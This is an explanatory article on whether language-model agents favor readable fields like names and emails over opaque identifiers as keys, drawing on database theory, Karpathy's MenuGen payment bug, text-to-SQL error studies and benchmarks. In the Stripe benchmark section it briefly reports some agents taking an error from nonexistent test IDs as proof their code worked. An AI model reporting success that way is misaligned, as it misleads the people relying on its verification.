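# Do language model agents favor human-readable fields over opaque identifiers when they design software and handle data?

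## Keys, names and what would count as a preference

Software often has to determine whether two records concern the same thing. For example, a shop's program may need to match a payment record to a customer's account record. Programmers call the field or fields used to match them a key. A key can be a readable field, which means something to a person, such as a name, an email address or a label. It can also be an opaque identifier, such as the customer number 5821 or a long random string, which has no meaning beyond identifying one record.

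Language models now make many of these choices. An agent is a language model that works in steps and can call tools, edit files or change records. It may design the tables of a new application, write the code that joins them, or look up a customer and issue a refund. No published study seems to measure directly whether such agents lean toward the readable field when the opaque identifier would be correct. The evidence comes from related problems, and much of it fits more than one explanation, so "key" and "preference" need exact definitions.

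### What a key has to do

A key must be unique. It must not change, or old records will point to nothing or to the wrong person. It must also be present everywhere records have to be matched. For example, a customer number can't be used to match a payment company's records if the company never received it.

*Constraints*, a chapter of the manual for the widely used PostgreSQL database, defines a primary key as a column or group of columns that identifies rows, with values that the database requires to be unique and never empty. A foreign key is a column whose values must match those in some row of another table. If the orders table has a foreign key to the products table, the database refuses any order for a product that does not exist, but it still accepts an order with an empty product number. Similarly, a column that is only declared unique will, by default, accept any number of rows with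 no value, so a table can require unique email addresses and still hold a hundred customers who have none. When a key changes, PostgreSQL can update the rows that refer to it, but only inside its own database, so it cannot correct copies of the key held elsewhere, such as in a payment company's records.

A natural key is taken from facts about the thing itself, such as an email address. A surrogate key is a value that the system makes up, often by counting upward. Where many machines create records at once and cannot easily share a count, designers often use a UUID (universally unique identifier), a 128-bit value that any machine can generate without asking a central registry. *RFC 9562*, the internet standard for UUIDs by Davis, Peabody and Leach, gives the example f81d4fae-7dec-11d0-a765-00a0c91e6bf6. The random version has 122 free bits, which allows 2^122 values, or about 5 × 10^36. If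 a system generates n of them, the chance that any two coincide is roughly n²/2^123, which is about one in 10^19 for a billion records.

The main argument for surrogate keys is that real-world values can change. Davis and colleagues make this point about name-based UUIDs, which a program computes by hashing some other value (hashing turns any text into a string of fixed length). They warn that values such as postal codes and licence numbers look unique and permanent when a designer picks them, but later turn out to need changing. A UUID computed from ana@example.com looks as random as any other, but a new address produces a new UUID, so a key can look opaque without being permanent.

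*OpenID Connect Core 1.0* (Sakimura, 2023), the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, forbids applications from using an email address, phone number or preferred username as a unique identifier for a user. A person's email address may change, and the organisation that issues the login may give an old address to someone new. To identify a user, an application can rely only on the issuer combined with an opaque "subject" value that the issuer never reassigns. The standard's sample record for a fictional Jane Doe includes her name, her email address and the subject value 248289761001, so a person or agent writing code against such a record has all three available.

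### Three users

The table shows a shop with three customers. Two share a name, and one logs in with a personal address but pays with a work address.

| User ID | Name | Email at login | Email at payment | Match by name | Match by email | Match by user ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5821 | Ana Costa | ana@example.com | ana@example.com | fails | works | works |
| 5822 | Ana Costa | acosta@example.org | acosta@example.org | fails | works | works |
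| 5823 | Ben Okafor | ben@example.com | okafor@work.example | works | fails | works |

The name fails on both Anas because two different people share the value. This is a collision. The email fails on Ben because one person has different values in two places, which is a mismatch. The symptoms differ too. A collision can give one Ana the other's purchase without any error message. A mismatch leaves Ben charged and without the thing he bought, and he will probably complain. (MenuGen, an application whose agent-written code matched payments to accounts by email address, had Ben's problem.)

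Combining the readable fields does not solve the problem. If the program requires both name and email to match, it can tell the Anas apart but still can't find Ben. Falling back on the name whenever the email fails would find Ben, but the program couldn't tell which Ana was paying if one of them used a new address.

The last column assumes that the shop sent the user ID when it passed the customer to the payment company, and that the payment record came back with the ID attached. The user ID works only if somebody has built that exchange, whereas both companies ask for the email address anyway. This convenience is a large part of the email address's appeal, and it is unrelated to legibility.

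### Where a readable field is the right choice

People search for customers by name, and a sales report that listed only customer numbers would be useless to most of its readers. *UUIDs Are Not Names*, a 2026 blog post by rinie, draws a sensible boundary. UUIDs go into primary keys, foreign keys and log lines, names go into whatever a person sees, and the system keeps the mapping between them. Git, the version-control program, already works this way. It identifies each saved state of a project by a long hash, while its users type branch names such as "main". Safety is another reason to show names. Davis and colleagues point out that people cannot tell at a glance whether someone has slightly altered a UUID, so a clerk who approves a refund should see the customer's name and address, not just a UUID.

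Some readable values even make good keys. A country code such as DE is short, a standards body keeps it unique, and it rarely changes. Mühle, Grüner and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey on Essential Components of a Self-Sovereign Identity*, discuss a conjecture that explains why such cases are special. Bryce Wilcox-O'Hearn argued in 2001 that a naming system is unlikely to be readable, free of collisions and independent of any central registrar all at once, a trade-off now known as Zooko's triangle. UUIDs give up readability. Country codes and email addresses depend on a registrar. Personal names have no registrar, and so they collide. (Blockchain name services have since combined all three properties, Mühle and colleagues report, at the price of heavy squatting on the names.)

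Sometimes an outside service returns only an email address. Matching on the address is then the best option, and a careful design would do it once, ask the user to confirm the link, and store the user ID for later use. So an agent that uses a readable field makes a mistake only when it relies on that field to establish identity even though a better key is available.

### The name of a field and the values in it

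A column's name can be readable when its values are not, and vice versa. A column called email that holds ana@example.com has a readable name and readable values. If the column were renamed f2, only its values would be readable. A column called user_id that holds UUIDs has a readable name but opaque values.

An agent that picks user_id may therefore be choosing it for its readable name, even though its value is opaque. Tool builders rely on readable names to guide agents. Anthropic's September 2025 guide *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends naming an input user_id rather than user, so that the agent knows which kind of value to supply.

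The two kinds of legibility also come apart in software that guesses the keys of undocumented databases. The program in *DBAutoDoc* (2026) gives each candidate for primary key a score:

score = 50·f(u) + 20·n + 15·d + 15·p

Here f(u) reflects how unique the values are, n is 1 if the column's name fits a usual pattern for primary keys and 0 if not, d reflects the data type, and p reflects the pattern of the values, with full marks for UUIDs and sequential integers and fewer for natural codes. A column of distinct UUIDs named user_id, in a table called user, scores 50 + 20 + 15 + 15 = 100, before a bonus for columns that look like surrogate keys. Renaming the column f2 removes the 20 points for naming and triggers a further rule that halves the score of any unique column with an atypical name. That leaves 40, below the program's default threshold of 70, so the name alone decides whether the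 program accepts the column.

People chose those weights, so they are not evidence of a language model's preferences. In *LLM-FK* (2026), a language model does choose the key, but the criteria in its prompt include favoring column names that contain "id", "key" or "code", so following them would not show the model's own preference either.

### Shortcuts and inductive bias

If agents do favor readable fields, shortcut learning is one possible cause. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), which applies it to decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows in a pasture but miss a cow on a beach because it learned to detect grass.

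Their toy experiment shows the mechanism. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they changed the positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to use position instead of shape. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on pictures of the same kind could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

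Tests of ordinary software have the same weakness. If every test customer has a distinct name and a single email address, code passes every test whether it matches customers by name, email or user ID. The tests can distinguish these methods only if they include customers like Ana and Ben.

Which rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the set of assumptions that makes some solutions easier to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to four sources: the architecture, the training data, the loss function (the quantity that training reduces) and the optimisation method. In the stars and moons example, the architecture mattered because the network was fully connected, which made position easy to use. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken that shortcut. For language models, the training data seems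 the most likely source, since sample code that looks users up by email would teach them to do the same. That is a conjecture, and the analogy is loose because most of the examples in the 2020 paper are image classifiers, not agents that design databases.

Geirhos and colleagues also borrow a rule from animal psychology to warn against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its results. Similar caution applies to preferences, because a missing field or a copying error can produce the same choice as a preference would.

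### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose an agent matches Ben's payment by email address rather than by an opaque identifier. The model may prefer readable fields, it may handle opaque values badly, or it may not have been given the right key.

In the strict sense, an agent has a readability preference if it still tends to choose the readable field when both fields are equally correct, available and easy to copy. "Preference" here refers only to a pattern of choices, which an experiment can measure, and not to what a model wants. For example, choosing an email over a user ID counts only if the agent has the ID in front of it, can reproduce it without trouble, and has no reason besides readability to use the email.

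An agent can select the right key and then garble it, so trouble with opaque values is separate from a preference about keys. Anthropic reports that agents handle natural-language names significantly better than cryptic identifiers, and that replacing UUIDs with more meaningful text made its model Claude more precise in retrieval tasks by reducing hallucinations. According to its guide, even numbering the items from zero has this effect. The number 3 is no more meaningful than a UUID, only shorter and easier to copy, so at least part of the gain must come from something other than meaning. Anthropic gives no figures for the effect, and retrieving an item is a different task from choosing a key.

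An agent may also use names because it was never given the identifiers. Anthropic's guide describes a tool for the chat service Slack that can give a detailed or a concise answer. In the guide's example, the detailed answer takes 206 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads) and includes the identifiers of threads, channels and users. The concise answer takes 72 tokens and leaves them out. An agent that has seen only the concise answer has to refer to people by name.

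Testing these possibilities requires different changes to the task. If the payment record includes the user ID, a missing key can't explain why an agent chooses the email. Replacing a UUID with a short ID such as 5823 mostly rules out difficulty with copying. If the agent still chose the email after both changes, in a task that made clear that email addresses can differ, it would be showing a preference.

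Models can score much lower on database design when the description they work from omits information. Chakrabarti, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?*, asked six models to design databases from written requirements and compared the results with reference designs. They scored foreign keys by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of proposed keys that were right with the share of right keys that the model proposed. No model exceeded 0.27 on requirements written by people. In a separate test, models described finished designs in words and then rebuilt the designs from those descriptions. Telling the models to make the descriptions complete raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on one collection from 0.228 to 0.909, which suggests that the descriptions written without that instruction had left out much of what the model needed.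 The researchers conclude that the requirements written by people also under-specify the designs. Some of the low scores reflect strict marking, because a foreign key counted only if both tables and both sets of columns matched the reference, and a sound alternative design could lose points. The scores do not distinguish a model that put an email address where an ID belonged from one that omitted the link, so they cannot show a preference in either direction.

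## An agent that matched payments to accounts by email address

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, found a fault like Ben's in code that an agent had written for him. His application, MenuGen, turns a photograph of a restaurant menu into a picture of each dish. Users sign in with a Google account and buy credits through the payment company Stripe. The agent's code matched payments to accounts by comparing the email address from Stripe with the one from Google. A user who gave the two companies different addresses could pay and receive no credits.

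He gave the fuller account in a blog post, *Vibe coding MenuGen*, which Wikipedia dates to 27 April 2025. He told the story again on 20 April 2026 at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia, whose *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) lists him among the speakers.

Karpathy said he had little or no web development experience, and he wrote none of MenuGen's code directly. He used Anthropic's model Claude in the code editor Cursor, pasting in documentation when the model got something wrong. He noticed the email matching while setting up payments, before he moved the application from development to public release, so no customer is known to have lost money. When he pointed out the problem, Claude rewrote the code to pass unique user IDs in the metadata of the request to Stripe.

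### How a purchase loses its credits

Karpathy did not publish the code, but Stripe's *Create a Checkout Session* and *Fulfill orders* describe the steps in such a payment. Suppose that Ben Okafor, user 5823, buys credits.

1. Ben signs in with Google, and MenuGen receives the address ben@example.com.
2. He clicks to buy credits. MenuGen's server asks Stripe to open a Checkout Session, which is Stripe's record of one customer's visit to the payment page. The request contains a price, a quantity and a web page to return to, but nothing that identifies Ben.
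3. The payment page asks for an email address, because MenuGen did not supply one. Ben types okafor@work.example.
4. The payment succeeds. Stripe sends MenuGen's server a message named checkout.session.completed, with the session attached.
5. The server takes okafor@work.example from the session and looks for an account with that address. It finds none, so MenuGen has Ben's money and Ben has no credits.

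The result depends on how the code handles an unknown address. If the server returns an error, Stripe resends the message several times, and every attempt fails for the same reason. If the server creates a new account for the address, the credits go into an account that Ben never opens. It would be worse if Ben had typed a shared office address that a colleague uses to sign in to MenuGen, because the colleague would get the credits and no error would appear.

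A developer who tried the purchase with the same email address throughout would see all five steps succeed. Karpathy found the bug by watching what the agent was doing, and he mentions a quick test only after the correction.

### Sending the user ID to Stripe and back

The correct design changes steps 2 and 5. MenuGen's server includes the user ID 5823 in its request, and Stripe returns that ID with the completed session. The server then adds the credits to account 5823, regardless of which email address Ben typed. Several fields on a Checkout Session could seem relevant to an agent writing this code.

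| Field | Who supplies the value | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| client_reference_id | The application | One string of up to 200 characters, such as a user ID |
| metadata | The application | A set of named values, such as user_id = 5823 |
| customer | The application or Stripe | Stripe's own ID for a customer, which the application can store beside its user ID |
| customer_email | The application | An address that fills in the email box on the payment page |
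| customer_details | The customer, while paying | The email address and other details that the customer entered |

Karpathy's corrected version used metadata, but client_reference_id would have worked as well, since Stripe provides it for matching sessions to an application's own records. Stripe suggests attaching "your user ID to a customer" as a typical use of metadata. Its *Metadata use cases* describes a similar case, in which an application stores a shopping cart's ID on the session so that it can find the cart after payment. Stripe also asks developers to keep personal data out of metadata, so an opaque ID belongs there rather than an email address.

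Another sound design is to leave the request unchanged and have MenuGen store Stripe's session ID next to Ben's user ID when it opens the session. MenuGen could then use the session ID in the message at step 4 to find his account. This requires somewhere to keep both IDs.

A developer could also try to make the email match more reliable. If MenuGen sent Ben's Google address as customer_email, the payment page would already contain it. If MenuGen instead passed the ID of an existing Stripe customer with a valid address, Stripe would fill in that address and prevent Ben from editing it. Mismatches would be rarer, but MenuGen would still match payments by email address. If Ben later changed the address on his Google account, Stripe's saved copy would be out of date and his next purchase would fail to match.

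Even with the user ID in place, the code needs a second opaque key, the session ID. Stripe warns that the delivery code may run several times for one payment, possibly at the same time, so the server has to record which session IDs it has already handled. Otherwise, Ben could receive his credits twice.

### Rejecting a key and failing to create one

Karpathy's description of the bug doesn't make clear whether the agent could have chosen a user ID instead. In *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), an edited transcript of the talk, he says "there wasn't a persistent user ID that it was trying to match up". He may mean that MenuGen had no such ID, or that it had one and the agent's code didn't use it.

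Claude fixed the code by adding user IDs to the request, which suggests that Stripe's payment record had not contained them before. The agent therefore probably did not choose an email address over a user ID in the same record, and only a choice like that could reveal a preference for readable fields.

It is harder to say whether a user ID existed elsewhere in the application. MenuGen still had no database when Karpathy wrote his post, so it may have had no users table in which to create one. But he had already set up Clerk, a login service, and as soon as he objected, the agent found unique user IDs to pass around, which may well have come from Clerk. If they did, the agent had access to a usable identifier and designed the payment step without it.

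Even then, the email address was more convenient, because Stripe returns it with the payment by default. Stripe's examples do not add a user ID. The sample record in *The Checkout Session object* has a null client_reference_id and empty metadata. The sample code for delivering an order retrieves the session, checks that the customer has paid, and leaves a comment where the developer must write the delivery step, without showing how to find the user.

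Karpathy began his payment code by pasting in the first snippet from Stripe's introductory documentation. If that snippet resembled these samples, the agent would have reached step 5 with a paid session, an email address and no user ID. Matching the payment to an account by email would have been the quickest way to finish. This is a guess, but it explains the bug without assuming that the agent prefers human-readable fields.

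The model quickly repaired the design after Karpathy objected, so it probably did not simply lack the ability to write a correct one. Karpathy does not quote his objection, though, and it may have contained the answer.

### The limits of the anecdote

Karpathy names Claude 3.7 as the model that built the first prototype, but he doesn't give the model version for the payment step, the prompt, or the number of attempts. Another run of the same request might have used user IDs from the start. He also chose the story for the talk as a favorite example of how weird agents can be, so it may not be typical.

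The bug is also older than Karpathy's talk suggests. In April 2026 he presented it as the kind of mistake that agents still make, but his example came from his 2025 post, and he gave no newer one. Earlier in the talk, he called December 2025 a clear turning point, after which the code came out fine and he could not remember when he had last corrected it. The MenuGen bug predates that change. Several generations of models have appeared since, and the anecdote doesn't show how often they would repeat the mistake.

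### Karpathy's explanation: nothing rewards good judgment

During the talk, the Sequoia partner Stephanie Zhan asked Karpathy whether human taste and judgment would matter less over time. He hoped that models would improve, but thought they probably had not because taste is "not part of the RL" (reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward). He said there is probably no reward for aesthetics, or not a good enough one. His examples were bloated code, copied passages, brittle abstractions, and a project in which he repeatedly asked a model to simplify a program and it could not.

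In the answer before his remark about reward, he used the email bug to argue that people must stay in charge of a program's design and insist on unique user IDs. Applying the remark to the bug is reasonable, but he did not do so himself.

The idea fits the bug fairly well if the reward comes from tests that include no customer like Ben, since both designs would pass them. But it is much easier to check whether payments are matched correctly than whether code is elegant, because adding one such customer to the tests would expose the fault. If reward is the cause, the problem is a missing test, which a laboratory could add.

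Karpathy (2026) makes a broader version of the argument in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which he had a language model write and then read through before posting. In its rough formula, a model's strength at a task grows with how easily a program can verify the result, how much attention laboratories gave the task in training, how well the data covers it, and its economic value. Payment matching is valuable and easy to verify, so on this account the weak point would have to be training attention or data coverage.

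A missing reward also doesn't explain why the agent favored email addresses in particular. It could explain why training didn't remove a habit of matching by email, but the habit would have to come from another source, such as sample code.

### Human programmers and email addresses

The same summary describes the agent's solution as "plausible code, but bad system design", and people can find it plausible too. OpenID Connect bans human developers from using email addresses to identify users, and some would presumably do so without the ban. But the ban doesn't show how often they would, so it can't be used to compare them with agents.

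This mistake can be more serious in sign-in systems than in MenuGen. If a company reassigns a former employee's email address, an application that finds accounts by email could let the new employee into the old account, including any messages and purchases in it. It would also lock out a user who had changed their email address.

People also have to learn how to link a payment to a record. In *How to fulfill Stripe order after checkout* (2021), a thread on the Indie Hackers forum, a developer building a tipping page did not know how to use Stripe's payment message to find the right database record. The code put only the recipient's name in the purchase description. One reply advised storing the record's ID in Stripe's metadata, which is how Claude later repaired MenuGen.

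The developer in the thread noticed that a link was missing and asked for help, while the agent used an email address instead and carried on. That difference may matter more in practice than the choice of field, because asking gives someone the chance to supply the right key. One forum thread and one anecdote are far too little to establish that agents make this error more often than people do. A fair comparison would give agents and people the same starting code and documentation, and count how many of each group's designs fail for Ben.

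### Stripe's benchmark of agent-built integrations

Stripe has a benchmark that comes close to testing this. Liang and Ho's *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?* describes 11 environments for realistic payment work. Some tasks involve only the server, such as migrating data or moving to a new version of Stripe's interface. Others also require changes to the web page and a test purchase in a browser. A third group covers one product in depth. The agents had a terminal, a browser and a search tool for Stripe's documentation, and most of the grading used automated tests of the finished software.

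Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on four tasks that covered both server and web page, and GPT-5.2 averaged 73% on two of the drills. These models, since replaced by newer ones, could evidently do much of the work that MenuGen's payments required. But Liang and Ho do not mention any check that a purchase reaches the right user of the application. In their example, the agent completes a payment and the grader looks for a corresponding successful Checkout Session in Stripe. Ben's purchase would pass that check, because his session succeeds and the credits go missing only afterwards, inside MenuGen.

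In one exercise, agents did have to go from readable text to opaque identifiers. They had to work out which requests had produced 20 ready-made payment pages. Each page showed what was for sale, but the answer required the product's ID, which agents had to look up in Stripe's catalog. They supplied over 80% of the correct parameters, so agents can often find and use an opaque identifier when a task requires one. The exercise doesn't show whether they would choose the ID or the product's name if either were accepted, because only the ID was.

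In the benchmark's software upgrade task, some agents tested their work with customer IDs that did not exist, received an error from Stripe, and took the error as proof that the code worked. A more successful run created realistic test data first. To test MenuGen's payment matching, realistic data would have to include a customer like Ben, and the grader would have to check that customer's balance in the application as well as the payment in Stripe.

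## Database work: grouping by name, choosing keys and reading column names

Ben's credits went missing because one person had two email addresses. A database query can fail for the opposite reason, when two people share a name. Suppose a shop has two customers named Ana Silva, one with 3 orders and one with 4. If the manager asks which customers have more than 5 orders, the right answer is none.

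A language model usually answers such a question by writing a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Researchers call this task text-to-SQL. The following query looks reasonable:

```sql
SELECT customers.name, COUNT(*)
FROM customers
JOIN orders ON orders.customer_id = customers.id
GROUP BY customers.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 5;
```

The database first matches each order to its customer by ID. It then groups the rows by name, counts the rows in each group, and keeps the groups with more than 5. Both Anas fall into a single group of 3 + 4 = 7 rows, so the query returns an Ana Silva with 7 orders, a customer who does not exist. Grouping by customers.id gives separate groups of 3 and 4 rows, so the query correctly returns nothing.

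Both versions are valid SQL, so the database returns no error. The mistake can also hide people. If the manager asked who had fewer than 5 orders, the query that groups by name would leave out both Anas.

The faulty query correctly joins the tables on the customer ID but then groups by name. The model had just written the ID's two-letter column name, so neither a missing key nor trouble with copying easily explains the switch. This makes the query a better test for a readability preference than MenuGen was.

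SQL's rules might explain the grouping by name, though. Many databases don't allow a grouped query to display a column unless it groups by that column or by a key that determines it, and grouping by the displayed name meets this requirement. *TailorSQL* (2025), which describes a text-to-SQL system that learns from an organization's past queries, includes an example query that displays venue names but groups by venue ID. That query runs only in more permissive databases, such as SQLite. Grouping by both ID and name works in the strict databases and still keeps different people named Ana separate.

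In the venue example, the model may also lack the information it needs. Several venues can share a name, but the table does not make clear which column is its primary key. The system therefore checks how people grouped their earlier queries and adds a hint to group by ID.

### Codex made errors in both directions

Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau (2022), in *Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models*, counted this mistake in Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. They used Spider, a benchmark that pairs questions about many databases with human-written reference queries. For each question, they gave Codex the table definitions, including keys, and three sample rows from each table.

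Codex answered 67.0% of the questions correctly when its query and the reference query were compared on one database. The score fell to 55.1% on a stricter test, which ran both queries on a set of generated databases to catch queries that agreed only by luck. The stricter test matters here because a query that groups by name gives the right answer on any database where no names repeat.

The researchers then hand-sorted 100 randomly chosen queries that ran but failed the stricter test. In 4% of these errors, Codex had grouped on a column that was not the primary key, such as a name or title, which corresponds to about 1.5% of all its predictions. In one example, the question asked for the full name and ID of each maker that designed more than 3 car models. Codex joined the tables on the makers' IDs and then grouped by full name, as in the Ana Silva query. The display rule does not explain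 this case, because Codex also displayed the ID but did not group by it.

With only four cases, a standard 95% interval is wide, running from about 1% to 10% of the errors. The 1.5% figure also understates how often Codex made this mistake when a question required grouping, because many questions need none.

A larger class, 14% of the annotated errors, includes a mistake in the opposite direction. Rajkumar and colleagues call these errors shortcuts, because Codex relied on particular table values or general knowledge instead of the words of the question. Asked how many car models the American Motor Company had made, Codex counted the rows where Maker = 1, probably because it had seen the company's ID in the sample rows. The query fails on any copy of the database where the company has a different ID. Here the model chose an opaque identifier when it should have used the readable name given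 in the question.

Some of the shortcuts use codes that mean something to a reader. Codex searched for ALN to find the airport at Alton, and for PPT to find templates described as "Presentation". The 14% therefore includes choices that are not opaque.

Codex was just as inconsistent about which column to display. On a question about all makers and models, the reference query returned the makers' numeric IDs, while Codex looked up their names. On another, about which airlines had flights from a certain airport, the reference returned names and Codex returned IDs. The annotators accepted both of Codex's answers as reasonable. These errors show no consistent preference for readable fields, and they come from a model that has long been superseded.

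### Reference answers that group by name

Benchmark writers make the same mistake. *R3* (Xia, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which one model writes a query and other models review it until the first model stops changing it. In a test with GPT-4 on the Spider benchmark, one question asked for the first names of all players and their average rankings. The reference query groups by first name, so it averages together the rankings of all players who share one. GPT-4 grouped by player ID, and its query was marked wrong. The question is loosely worded, but few people would want an average that combines different players.

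Xia and colleagues attribute 30.5% of the failures they examined, or 4.5% of all the examples in that part of Spider, to faulty reference queries. Some of the faults don't involve grouping. Another reference query is meant to find professionals who performed two or more types of treatment, but it counts repeated treatments of the same type.

When a reference query groups by name, the effect on scoring and training depends on the data. The table shows how an automatic grader treats each kind of query, assuming that any shared names change the answer.

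| Reference query groups by | Names in the data | Model groups by name | Model groups by ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | All different | Accepted | Accepted |
| Name | Some shared | Accepted | Rejected |
| ID | All different | Accepted | Accepted |
| ID | Some shared | Rejected | Accepted |

In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded when its query is accepted. If no two customers in the test data share a name, grouping by name and grouping by ID earn the same reward, so training doesn't change the model's habit of grouping by name. If some customers do share a name but the reference query wrongly groups by name, training rewards the wrong query and penalizes the correct one. The model learns to group by ID only when the data contains shared names and the reference query is correct.

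*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) lists wrong or missing group keys among the faults its researchers corrected in reference queries. For a question about which movies have the most ratings, the original query grouped by movie title, which would combine the ratings of a film and a remake with the same title. The corrected query groups by movie ID and title. It also fixes a miscount of movies without ratings, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the grouping.

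Faulty reference queries may therefore be a source of the habit. People wrote queries that group by name, models learned from human code, and some graders then rewarded models for grouping by name. This explanation could hold even if models favor readable fields no more than people do.

Models can also recognize the problem when they check for it. In another example from Xia and colleagues, the task was to find the phone number of the school with the most high-scoring test takers, and the first query grouped by school name. A reviewing model objected that school names may not be unique and recommended using the school code. The final query dropped the grouping because the question did not need it. Claude's repair of MenuGen also came only after an objection.

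### Newer error counts

A later analysis covers many more errors than the 100 from Codex. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, Shen, Wan and colleagues (2026) sorted 4,602 incorrect queries from four text-to-SQL systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o into 27 types of error. Faulty grouping falls within a broader type for aggregation, so the classification does not distinguish grouping by name from grouping by ID.

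Shen and colleagues counted a query as correct if its result matched the reference query's result on the benchmark's database. A query that grouped by name would have passed unless that database contained a shared name that changed the answer, so their sample would miss some of these mistakes. The models are also old, and how often current models group by name is still uncertain.

Zhang, Miao and Wang (2026), in *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design*, merged 19 Spider databases into one with 78 tables and tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4 mini, on it. Of the model's 92 failures, 29.3% involved the path of joins from one table to another. For example, a query about atoms in molecules with single bonds needs three tables, but a model may join only two.

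In the faulty queries that Zhang and colleagues print, the joins all use ID columns, such as molecule_id, bond_id and station_id. The model's mistake was in its choice of tables. These joins are weak evidence against a preference for readable fields, because the databases left little choice. An orders table normally stores the customer's ID, not the name, so only the ID can connect it to the customers table. In MenuGen, the email address was the field that both sides already had. Both cases fit a simpler explanation, that models use whatever field the two records share.

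Models sometimes refer to an ID column that a table doesn't have. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a system running GPT-3.5 linked two tables in a bank's database through a column called disp_id, which one of them lacked. Instead of raising an error, SQLite used a column of that name from elsewhere in the query, so the condition was true for every row and filtered nothing. A model that strongly favored names would be unlikely to invent an ID column.

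Using the ID doesn't guarantee a correct count, either. In a chemistry example from Zhang and colleagues, a certain atom has 498 connections, but unnecessary joins to the tables of bonds and molecules reduce the count to 377, because the database drops every row whose ID is empty. Joins can also inflate a count. When a table of users is joined to their posts, a user's ID repeats for each post, so counting rows counts posts instead of users.

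### Models as designers of tables

In text-to-SQL tasks, the database already has its keys. An agent that builds a new application must choose them itself, and a preference for readable keys could do more harm there because every order, refund and message will refer to the key it picks.

Chakrabarti and colleagues, whose tests of database design found low scores for foreign keys, also scored primary keys together with other columns that must be unique. When models worked from written requirements with a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best F1 scores, 0.407 on one collection of designs and 0.345 on another. With a few worked examples added, the small model Llama-3.1-8B improved from 0.199 to 0.373 on the first collection. The choice of keys evidently depends in part on the examples a model has just seen.

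In a separate experiment, researchers hid part of a finished design and asked GPT-4o-mini to restore it. They grouped the hidden keys by whether the rest of the design contained cues to them, such as a pattern in the column names or a visible relationship. For example, a customer_id column in an orders table, next to a customers table, would be a strong cue to a hidden foreign key. The scores below are recall, the share of hidden keys that the model restored.

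| Hidden part of the design | Cues remain | No such cues |
|---|---|---|
| Primary and unique keys | 0.872 | 0.635 |
| Foreign keys | 0.687 | 0.288 |

The drop for foreign keys is much larger, which suggests that the model used readable column names to find the links between tables. However, the keys without cues may also be harder in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean. Chakrabarti and colleagues add that the scores can't show whether the model reasoned its way to a key or repeated a common design convention. Following convention would be enough to restore many keys called id.

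When GPT-4o-mini worked from a prose description of the incomplete design written by a model, its recall for keys with cues fell from 0.878 to 0.625 for primary and unique keys, and from 0.688 to 0.444 for foreign keys.

These figures, like the earlier foreign-key scores, don't measure whether models choose natural or surrogate keys. The masking experiment shows even less about preference, because the columns already existed and the model only had to recognize which ones were keys.

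In *On the Limitations of Large Language Models for Conceptual Database Modeling*, Félix, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) had people judge 18 database designs by GPT-5.1 and Qwen-3. They wrote three increasingly complex descriptions of a hospital's system for managing staff, patients and visitors, and each model turned every description into a design under three kinds of prompt. The judges used a 26-item checklist. Among other things, they checked whether primary and foreign keys followed a consistent pattern and whether the design correctly marked columns as unique or required.

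The best combination, GPT-5.1 with a second pass to check its own work, satisfied 65% of the checklist on average. No design met the researchers' threshold for structural robustness and data integrity. Qwen-3 sometimes declared a foreign key between two tables and sometimes only added a column that looked like one, which could then refer to a patient who does not exist.

GPT-5.1 made a different kind of mistake, even though every key involved was an ID. It linked each visitor's entry record to both a hospital and a department, although the department already belongs to a hospital. A record could therefore contain contradictory links, one to hospital A and one to a department of hospital B.

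Opaque identifiers can also fail to identify people. Visitors to the hospital borrow numbered cards, so one person may have card 17 in the morning and another may have it in the afternoon. Qwen-3's design did not allow a card to have several visitors over time, which Félix and colleagues point out undermines the hospital's ability to trace who went where. An email address has the same weakness if a company gives it to a new employee.

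The hospital descriptions also offered natural keys, since doctors and nurses in Brazil have professional registration numbers. A model could have identified staff by these numbers or by a made-up staff ID, but the checklist did not record which it used. The design fragments in the paper use columns such as hospital_id and hospital_department_id, which look like surrogate keys, but there are too few fragments to establish a tendency. Félix and colleagues have published all the raw designs, so anyone could count the natural and surrogate keys in them. The count would be only preliminary evidence, because it would cover a single hospital and two models that newer ones have since surpassed.

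### How much descriptive column names help

The evidence that models benefit from readable names is much more direct. Codex already seemed to do better when questions shared words with column names. On the stricter measure, it scored 55.1% on Spider and 42.9% on a variant whose questions don't explicitly mention column names. The variant covers only some of the questions, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

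Later researchers renamed the columns instead of changing the questions. According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier study, SNAILS, found that more meaningful table and column names raised accuracy by 5–10%. They found smaller gains in their own tests, in which a language model renamed the tables and columns and the new names were presented through views, which look like tables but draw on the original data. After a column called label became carcinogenic_flag, for example, the model could find the carcinogenic compounds.

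Zhang and colleagues found that renaming alone raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points across the systems and models they tried. GPT-5.4 mini, the newest of the models, gained least on the harder of two benchmarks, moving from 52.8% to 52.9%, or about one question out of 767. On the easier benchmark it went from 81.7% to 82.5%, or about four questions out of 502. It gained more, 2.7 and 2.8 points, from views that joined related tables in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may already cope with some unclear names.

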